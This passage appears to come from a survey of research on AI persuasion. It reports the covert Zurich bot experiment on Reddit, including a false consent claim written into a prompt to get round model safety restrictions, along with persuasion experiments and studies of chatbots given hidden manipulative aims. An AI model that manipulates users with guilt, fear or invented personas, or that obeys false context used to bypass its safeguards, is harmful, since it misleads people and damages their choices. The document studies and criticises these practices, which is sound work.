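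Graff holds that autonomy has at least two parts. People must be able to act on real reasons for what they do, which fake news and irrational fears prevent. Their decisions must also fit reasonably well with their own commitments and plans. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Going to one concert instead makes little difference. But if the platform gets her to go out night after night by reaching her when she feels insecure, she may have a fair reason for each evening out and still fail to carry out her plan.

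Someone who thinks that only deception and harm matter would see nothing wrong if the photographs were genuine and Alice enjoyed the concerts. If she regrets neglecting French, they could call that an ordinary harm. This covers many of Graff's cases, and part of the dispute is verbal, since Graff also uses the word "harm" for damage to autonomy. The views differ in substance if the concerts make Alice just as happy as French would have. In that case, only on Graff's account was it wrong for a company to steer a year of her evenings for advertising revenue, with no regard for what she had set out to do.

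The complaint seems reasonable, but it is hard to limit what the account covers. Graff describes a man who has decided, after long thought, to give his money to a wildlife charity. An acquaintance who knows this still describes starving children to him in vivid detail. Graff finds this problematic, yet people are surely allowed to argue against each other's decisions, and sometimes they should. Graff's best answer is that autonomy comes in degrees and that the danger lies in repeatedly exploiting passing moods. This makes the account more useful for judging a product over months than for judging a single conversation. Graff gives examples of the risk but does not measure how often it occurs.

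Graff writes about social media feeds, but a chatbot whose replies are selected for changing opinions similarly fails to account for what its users care about. The failure is harder to excuse in a chatbot because users can tell it their plans, as the smoker did. On Graff's account, the smoker's craving is a passing state and quitting is her commitment, which supports asking her again in the morning.

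### The experiment on r/changemyview

On 26 April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly experimented on its users. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025 the researchers had posted replies written by language models from accounts that appeared to belong to people, although the forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

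The researchers, who have remained anonymous, described their method in a draft called *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

1. A model screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. A computer randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three groups. In the generic group, the models saw only the post. In the personalised group, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the "community aligned" group, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.
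3. The system generated sixteen possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes. The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content.

A model read each poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess their traits. Its prompt, which appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, listed clues to look for, such as regional slang, local sports teams and mentions of college or parenting. The prompt also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, say the researchers included this false statement to get around the models' safety restrictions.

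Many of the replies used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one written as a male survivor of statutory rape, who says he was 15 when a 22-year-old woman targeted him. Another criticises Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claims experience working at a domestic violence shelter. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers began with 34 accounts, but 21 had their posts hidden from other users within two weeks. The accounts posted about 1,700 comments in all.

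### The results and their weaknesses

The draft gives these success rates:

| Source of the reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the poster's inferred traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models given only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Headlines were mostly about the gap between the AI replies and the human ones. Profiling users was the most intrusive part of the design, but the first two rows show no detectable difference from it. The intervals are wide enough that it could have helped somewhat or done nothing.

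The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply but assigned none to human persuaders. The human figure covers direct replies from ordinary users, however little effort they made, while each AI reply had been selected from sixteen candidates. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individuals who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year, and the personalised AI replies ranked in the 99th percentile. The results also held after the researchers adjusted for how quickly the replies appeared.

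Missing data are a bigger worry. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, discarding those that later disappeared. If people were more likely to delete a post when the replies had failed to persuade them, the reported AI success rate is too high. If the three groups were equal in size and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the combined AI rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%. That is still more than double the human rate, though including deleted posts might change that rate too.

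Even a reliable count of deltas would not show what persuaded people. People reasonably give weight to a survivor's account of sexual violence, but if the survivor does not exist, they may have awarded a delta because of false evidence rather than a good argument. Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy on a site that rewards changing one's mind, and nobody asked the posters weeks later what they believed. Alpert and Adams add that the study did not control for bots and trolls, so some of the posters it counted as persuaded may have been other language models.

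### The approval, the defence and the objections

The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The committee saw the plan in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, and the lead researcher left the university that September, before the experiment began. The university says responsibility therefore lies with the researchers. Alpert and Adams also object that the researchers originally planned to use arguments based on values and never sought approval for the change to personalised replies.

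In their defence, the researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that malicious users of AI won't ask for permission. They considered their 10 to 15 posts a day negligible compared with the forum's 7,000. They also called the setting ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views.

This last point has some merit. The posters had agreed to use the forum and had invited people to change their minds. But they had not agreed to receive replies from machines with made-up biographies, which the forum's rules gave them reason not to expect, or to have their past comments searched for personal traits. Other people who read the threads had not asked anyone to persuade them.

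In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may do without advance consent if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers need a school's permission to study its pupils. The moderators said they would have refused. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, reports that the researchers contacted them on 17 March, after the experiment had ended. The public announcement came almost six weeks later.

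Others emphasised the damage to the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. One moderator, who had valued the forum as a "safe human place", told Ho that he felt violated. Both complaints apply even if nobody came away with a false belief about the topic under discussion.

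The university told the moderators that it had formally warned the principal investigator, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The researchers then decided not to publish and issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit said it would do more to verify that its users are human.

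### Deceiving people who have agreed to take part

Laboratory researchers deceive people too. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants talked to chatbots with undisclosed incentives. But the participants had consented to take part, and the researchers excluded extreme and illegal harms and revealed the incentive and the study's purpose at the end. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) told participants only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model, but let them stop at any time. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), where persuaders argued about quiz questions, the debriefing included the correct answers to all questions except forecasts, which matters because participants who leave with a false belief can suffer from it later.

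Before the interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers warned participants that they might see misleading or emotionally manipulative chatbot behaviour and could skip any scenario. Nobody skipped one. This approach can show how people judge manipulation, but not whether they would notice it without a warning.

A field experiment can answer that kind of question. On r/changemyview, people were discussing opinions they had chosen to post, among competing replies. They were unpaid and had no reason to suspect a study. The researchers reported that no user had raised concerns that their comments came from an AI. A laboratory study could not have shown this, because its participants expect something artificial. However, posts from 21 accounts were hidden, which suggests that Reddit's own systems detected the accounts better than users did.

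Field experiments can include some consent. Velez and colleagues ran theirs for eight weeks with people who had signed up, and set up instant alerts so that they could respond to unsafe conversations. But their participants knew they were using an AI, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to a machine they take for a person. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested that researchers could study this by asking a forum's members whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research, without saying when or on what subject. Researchers could also start a forum whose rules allow such posts. The commenter suspected that most members would say no and that few people would join the new forum.

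## Experiments on how far chatbots change minds

Experiments with consenting participants give more reliable estimates of how persuasive chatbots are than the Reddit study does. In the largest experiments, a chatbot argues openly for a position, usually a political one, and researchers measure how much participants' opinions change.

### Model size, training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues published the biggest set of these experiments in *Science* in December 2025. They had 19 models, including some of the most advanced as of May 2025, argue with British adults about 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. They wanted to know what makes a model persuasive, partly because the answer affects who will have persuasive models. The few companies that can afford the largest models will have the advantage if size matters most, but almost anyone can have a persuasive model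 if a cheap training method is enough.

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model on text came with about 1.6 more points of persuasion, but post-training could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points. The August 2024 version, which was about the same size, moved them by 8.6 points, and GPT-4.5, which outsiders believe is much larger, moved them by 10.5. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

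Post-training also helped small models. An open model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when a reward model chose among its draft replies. The reward model added only about 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of the companies' own models, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another.

The researchers also varied the model's instructions. A basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and others told it to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, which told it to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals did worse than the basic prompt. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

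To find out why the factual prompt worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among those using the companies' own models.

Many of the claims were wrong, however. A model with web search rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30%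 of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

This does not mean that the false claims persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make information up. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than the same model with the ordinary factual prompt, but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

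### Elections and conspiracy theories

People might change their minds about an obscure policy but not about whom to vote for. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues tested this. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

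Support moved by two or three points out of 100 towards the chatbot's candidate, mostly among people who had started on the other side. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3, though Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* puts the second figure at almost four. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but well above what he would expect from campaign adverts. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

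The same method had larger effects elsewhere. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to ten points, and Rand said about one in ten respondents there changed how they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In Massachusetts, a chatbot moved opinions on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than ten points. Prior knowledge may explain much of the difference, since most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by late 2024, whereas few people in Massachusetts probably had settled views on psychedelics.

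Facts seemed to matter here too. Lin and colleagues examined 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying factual information was among the best predictors of successful persuasion, while emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were less effective. The chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But in every country studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

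The idea that a chatbot could change firmly held beliefs with evidence owes much to an earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which GPT-4 Turbo talked to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Many psychologists thought such beliefs would resist evidence because they met emotional needs. The chatbot answered each person's own reasons for believing, and belief fell by about 20%. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have since applied the approach to theories that are still developing, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

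In 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could promote conspiracy theories as effectively as it debunked them. They recruited people who were unsure about a theory, so that their belief could move either way. An ordinary version of GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 11.9 when it argued in favour. The difference in size could be due to chance. A version without safeguards had similar effects.

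### The contest with human experts

None of these experiments shows whether a skilled person could have done as well. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the 2026 contest that included champion debaters. It had 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether a person or an AI was writing to them. In the first three of its four experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions, and the AI used the factual prompt that had worked best before.

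The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. They first recruited 132 ordinary people from Prolific. They also ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations, received the issues a week ahead. The best performer in every group except the first won £1,000.

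| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, since an average can hide an exceptional individual. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

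Of the debaters, 43 came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what it would have said at any point. After coaching, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. The 4.6-point lead in the table is based on the AI's average over several experiments. Compared with the AI in their own round, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

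Slowing the AI down was much more effective. In one condition, the researchers limited it to replies of roughly 55 words that arrived after about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' pace. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. People also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

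The researchers conclude that the AI is more persuasive than people because it provides more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

That pattern is strong, but it may not be the whole explanation. The restriction changed the messages' length, speed and number of claims at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The debaters' results also fit the explanation less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly three claims to fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made about twelve and did no better. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they also persuaded people in some other way.

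### Signatures and donations

A person can agree with a cause and do nothing about it. In a fourth experiment in the contest, the AI and 18 canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had worked for the charity for seven years. Participants could donate as much of a £1 bonus as they liked. Compared with a control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

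Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts rather than more donors. Although the canvassers were typing to strangers and might well do better in person, they were experienced fundraisers working for a familiar charity, and the AI raised three times as much extra money as they did.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

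The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinion of the petition more than most other strategies did, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments to larger ones by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies increased it the most, by 23.7 points. Using only facts would have won about two-thirds as many extra signatures as the combined prompt.

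The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. With only eight strategies in one experiment and fifteen conditions in the other, a moderate relationship between the two effects would be easy to miss. But a further analysis suggests why they might differ. Attitudes moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, who needed a reason to act right away rather than more arguments for the cause.

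So the number of claims may explain how chatbots change opinions but not how they change behaviour. The donation experiment doesn't settle this, because its AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but people rated it above the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, including emotion and planning.

### Is this rational persuasion?

If chatbots change opinions mainly by supplying evidence, they seem to be persuading rationally. In these experiments, evidence worked better than appeals to identity or values, including on people who disagreed at the start. Some theories of political psychology predict the opposite, because they hold that people defend their side whatever the evidence.

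People also sensibly take some account of where the evidence comes from. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT talked with people who held a misconception about economics and argued for the consensus among economists. It persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased.

The truth seems to have some advantage too. In the first of the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When they told the model to use only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model would not argue for the theory, but it was also less persuasive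 when it did. One would expect this if people respond to the quality of evidence, since good evidence is usually harder to find for a false theory.

People in these experiments were bad at telling true claims from false ones. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and they left people feeling they had learned just as much. In the conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o, people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than the arguments against it, even though more of the claims supporting it were false.

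A chatbot could still mislead people if it made only true claims, a practice that Costello and colleagues call paltering. It could argue that a government staged a disaster by truthfully listing the government's past lies, the documents it has refused to release and the officials who resigned soon after the disaster. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

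The conversations in the contest typically lasted 14 minutes, so a chatbot that made 37 claims made one about every 23 seconds. In that time the participant had to read replies of nearly 300 words each and type answers. This is similar to the example of the chatbot that makes sixty true claims about a sleep supplement in a few seconds, except that some of the claims in the contest were false. Participants were free to reject what they read, but they could not have checked much of it.

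They may not have tried very hard either, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they believe they are talking to an AI. Objecting to a claim is one of the main ways to test it, so people who see no point in objecting lose some protection. But the effect may depend on the subject, because recognising the chatbot as an AI made no difference in the earlier experiment on dubious beliefs.

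Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more people, but their data do not show which is right. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader, or people might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with careful reasoning, but the third is a mental shortcut that a chatbot can exploit because it can produce a long list of claims for almost any conclusion.

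One result counts against the idea that people were merely overwhelmed. Opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster than ones they have thought through, but the AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its original size as the human persuaders' effect did. Another result is harder to interpret. After hearing the case for a conspiracy theory, participants talked to a second chatbot that corrected the false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. They may have been weighing the new evidence or believing whichever chatbot spoke last.

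*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that the people who changed their minds most tended to enjoy thinking hard, which suggests that they were following the arguments. They also tended to trust AI more. The study also found that about one in six remarks, from humans and models alike, relied on a fallacy.

On balance, people in these experiments responded fairly sensibly to what looked like evidence, given what they could see. Whether this was rational persuasion depends largely on facts they could not see, such as whether the claims were true and what the chatbot had left out. Hearing 37 accurate and representative claims is much the same experience as hearing 37 selective ones. Argyle argues similarly in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that, in a democracy, the better argument can win only if people have access to reliable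 information about many positions.

A better test would be to give participants the transcript, a search engine and a few days, and then ask for their views again. If most of the change in their views lasted, the case for calling it rational would be much stronger. This would be close to Tarsney's test. Researchers have so far run follow-up surveys after longer gaps, but have not asked participants to check anything.

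### Paid attention and fading effects

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and nearly all were online survey participants. Those in the *Science* study usually chatted for longer than their fee required, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But they had already set the time aside, and no other activities were competing with the chatbot for their attention. Researchers have so far found much less influence on political views outside surveys.

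The effects also shrink over time. After a month, participants in the *Science* study who had talked with GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of the original change, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. Five to ten months after the contest with experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the donors received another £1 after four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

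An effect of 1.9 points from one conversation most of a year earlier is still surprisingly large, and it could matter in a close election if enough people had such conversations. But it is far smaller than the figures in most headlines. The experiments also tested only small actions, either giving a signature or donating part of a £1 bonus. Researchers would need different experiments to find out whether a chatbot could persuade someone to refuse a vaccine or give away a month's salary.

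In the contest with experts, the human persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to, and a message from a friend or a doctor may be more persuasive than one from a debater or a chatbot. They also could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. These rules kept out AI-written text but probably slowed the persuaders down. A campaign's staff would have stock answers ready, so the AI's lead over them might be smaller.

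## Experiments in which the chatbot has a hidden aim

In most of the experiments above, the chatbot argued openly for one side. An operator that earns a commission would usually prefer its chatbot to look like a neutral adviser, and people who believe it is neutral have less reason to be wary. To study this, researchers write an aim into the system prompt and present the chatbot to participants as an ordinary assistant.

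Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India on questions of public policy, personal finance and health.

### Counting tactics and counting changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues count a deliberate attempt to get around or weaken someone's reasoning as manipulation even when it fails. Manipulation therefore always involves process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it works and the resulting belief or action is against the person's interests.

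They measured the two harms separately. For process harm, they counted how many of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. An energy supplier's chatbot might use them like this to sell a fixed tariff:

- guilt: "Your children will be the ones sitting in the cold."
- fear: "Families on variable tariffs are losing their homes."
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or running down another group: "The people who complain about fixed tariffs just want you to pay their share."
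- doubt about one's surroundings, including the news and other people: "The papers won't tell you what is really happening to prices."
- doubt about one's own perception: "I think you're misremembering your last bill."
- false promises: "You will never pay more than £50 a month again."
- pressure to conform: "Everyone on your street has switched."
- false urgency or scarcity: "This offer ends tonight", when it doesn't.

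The study measured outcome harm by counting the people who changed their beliefs or took an action afterwards. This is a loose measure, because neither option in these tasks was clearly bad for the participant. Someone who moved money from a risky fund to a steady one at the chatbot's urging counted towards outcome harm but may well have been better off.

Each participant gave an initial view, learned more about the subject and gave a final view. In the policy task, British participants considered high-speed rail, live facial recognition or tax breaks for private schools. They could then agree to sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and one that might gain or lose 25% in a year, and could stake a real £1 bonus on their strategy. In the health task, they compared two supplements, such as two sleep tablets.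 One tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other worked more slowly and had few side effects. Participants could give up some of their bonus for a short trial of the supplement they preferred.

About a third of participants learned about the subject from flip cards that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert aim, such as getting them to put more money in the risky fund. For half of these people, the system prompt also contained instructions to use specific manipulative cues. For the other half, it contained only the aim and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent information.

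### Large effects in finance, small ones in health

The table shows how many people ended up on the side that the chatbot or the cards promoted. The rows on switching include only people who started on the other side.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Chatbot given only an aim | Chatbot also told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
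| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot had its largest effects in finance, where it persuaded most of the people who had preferred the other fund. In health, the version with only an aim did no better than the cards at getting people to switch, and it was worse at strengthening existing preferences. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable in the health task. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in caution about health made its conversation duller.

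Part of the difference between topics comes from the cards. The health cards contained what looked like user reviews, including one saying the user fell asleep within 15 minutes, while the finance cards contained short comments from analysts. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured option, the health cards strengthened that preference in 58% of cases and the finance cards in only 17%. The chatbot was therefore compared with a much weaker baseline in finance. The results support testing each topic separately, but they don't show that people are three or four times easier to manipulate about money than about their health.

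Changes in belief also did not reliably lead to action. In the policy task, the chatbot increased petition signing, but its effect on donations was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In the health task, the version told to use cues changed many people's preferences but did not noticeably increase how many paid for a trial.

The results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate or pay in the policy and health tasks, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons combined people who had talked to the chatbot with people who had read the cards, so they show a different response to the whole exercise without showing whether the chatbot manipulated Indian participants more or less effectively. The policies and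 the value of the bonuses also differed between countries. Akbulut and colleagues are right that a company shouldn't assume its British results apply in India, but comparing the chatbot's effect over the cards in each country would be better evidence about manipulation.

### More manipulation, much the same effect

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model was told to use such cues, and 8.8% did when it was given only an aim. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering were the most common cues. So a model may use some manipulative tactics simply because it has a goal, even when told not to deceive.

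Another language model rated the conversations. It classified 95% of a set of clear examples correctly but agreed with lay labellers on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Experts who reviewed some of the difficult examples agreed little with the model and even less with the lay labellers. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the gap between them is probably real because the same model rated both groups of conversations.

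Cues appeared in more than three times as many replies in one version as in the other, but the two versions had similar effects on people's policy views. They converted 49% and 46% of the people who had started on the other side, a difference that could be due to chance. The cues also had no consistent relationship with success in individual conversations. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained othering or doubts about their surroundings, and less likely in those that contained appeals to guilt or fear. None of the cues was significantly associated with signing or donating.

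The model may have turned to guilt and fear when a participant was already resisting, so these correlations do not show that the tactics backfire. Researchers would have to assign individual tactics at random to find out whether they do.

Even so, a company that tried to prevent manipulation by blocking every reply that contained one of the eight cues might hardly reduce its chatbot's influence. In the version that had only an aim, 91% of replies contained no cue, and people changed their minds almost as often. Blocking the cues would still be worth doing if guilt trips are wrong in themselves.

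Tactics may still make a difference. In the health task, the version told to use cues got 55% of people to switch supplements, compared with 41% for the version with only an aim. The version told to use cues was also better at strengthening existing preferences in finance. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the model used more of them in the other tasks. The instruction not to deceive may also have made the version with only an aim less persuasive.

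### Advice against the user's interests

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants options that were clearly better or worse. Each participant read three requests for advice, which the researchers had written. Some read requests about purchases, such as a fitness tracker with certain features and a maximum price. Others read requests about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

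One of the four options best answered the request. For purchases, the other three were a product that looked like a scam, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and a cheap product whose subscription fees would exceed the budget over time. For emotional problems, the best option was to deal with the situation and seek support, and the others were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Participants rated the options out of ten, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

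The chatbot had three versions. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The second had a points system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best one. The third had the same points system and a list of psychological tactics, including charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

With both manipulative versions, people switched to a harmful purchase in about 60% of cases. With the neutral version, the rate was 28% according to the paper's results and 36% according to its abstract. For emotional problems, the rate of harmful switches was about 42% with either manipulative version and 13% with the neutral one. The manipulative versions also made people less likely to find the best answer. In the purchase scenarios, people switched to the best option in 32% of cases with the neutral version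 and about 5% with the manipulative ones.

The figure for the neutral chatbot is lower but still quite high. GPT-4o may have given poor advice without being told to, or people may have changed their minds for reasons of their own. Either way, it would be wrong to blame the hidden aim for all the harmful choices people made after talking to the manipulative versions.

The list of tactics did not make the third version noticeably more effective than the second, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to manipulate people. But the second version also had instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with each user's personality and to choose a strategy accordingly, and it had presumably learned about guilt trips and flattery in training. The experiment therefore shows that giving a model a list of tactics adds little, but it doesn't show how much the tactics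 themselves contribute.

This suggests that an unscrupulous shop would need no expertise in psychology, because it could write its aim into a system prompt and leave the model to work out how to achieve it.

Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to influence. In the purchase scenarios, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches, and there was weaker evidence that unemployed people and people who trusted AI did too. The study tested many traits on few participants, so some of these links could easily be due to chance.

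### Hidden aims that are meant to help

A hidden aim can also be benevolent. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people in the US and the UK chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps work, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The model had a harmful hidden aim, a helpful one or none. If a user said they felt lonely, for instance, a harmful aim might be to make them depend on the chatbot. A helpful aim could be to support them while leaving them free to rely on other people. Other harmful aims included getting users to give up personal data, put work before their health, or spend money. In half of the conditions, the model also had facts about the user.

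Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement related to the aim. People who asked about mental health apps, for example, rated how much they agreed that paid tools generally work better than free practices. Ratings moved up or down by an average of about 16 points out of 100. The median change was close to zero, however, so participants did not typically raise their ratings. Changes were almost the same size in a smaller experiment with a Gemini model.

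The researchers note that even a helpful aim can be paternalistic, since a chatbot might steer someone, for the good of society, away from a choice they had carefully considered.

The researchers then tested existing methods of detecting manipulation. Using prompts from earlier research, they had GPT-4o score every conversation on measures such as truthfulness, fairness and use of manipulative tactics. Eight of the nine scores were essentially unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the chatbot was overall, correlated only weakly with belief change (0.14).

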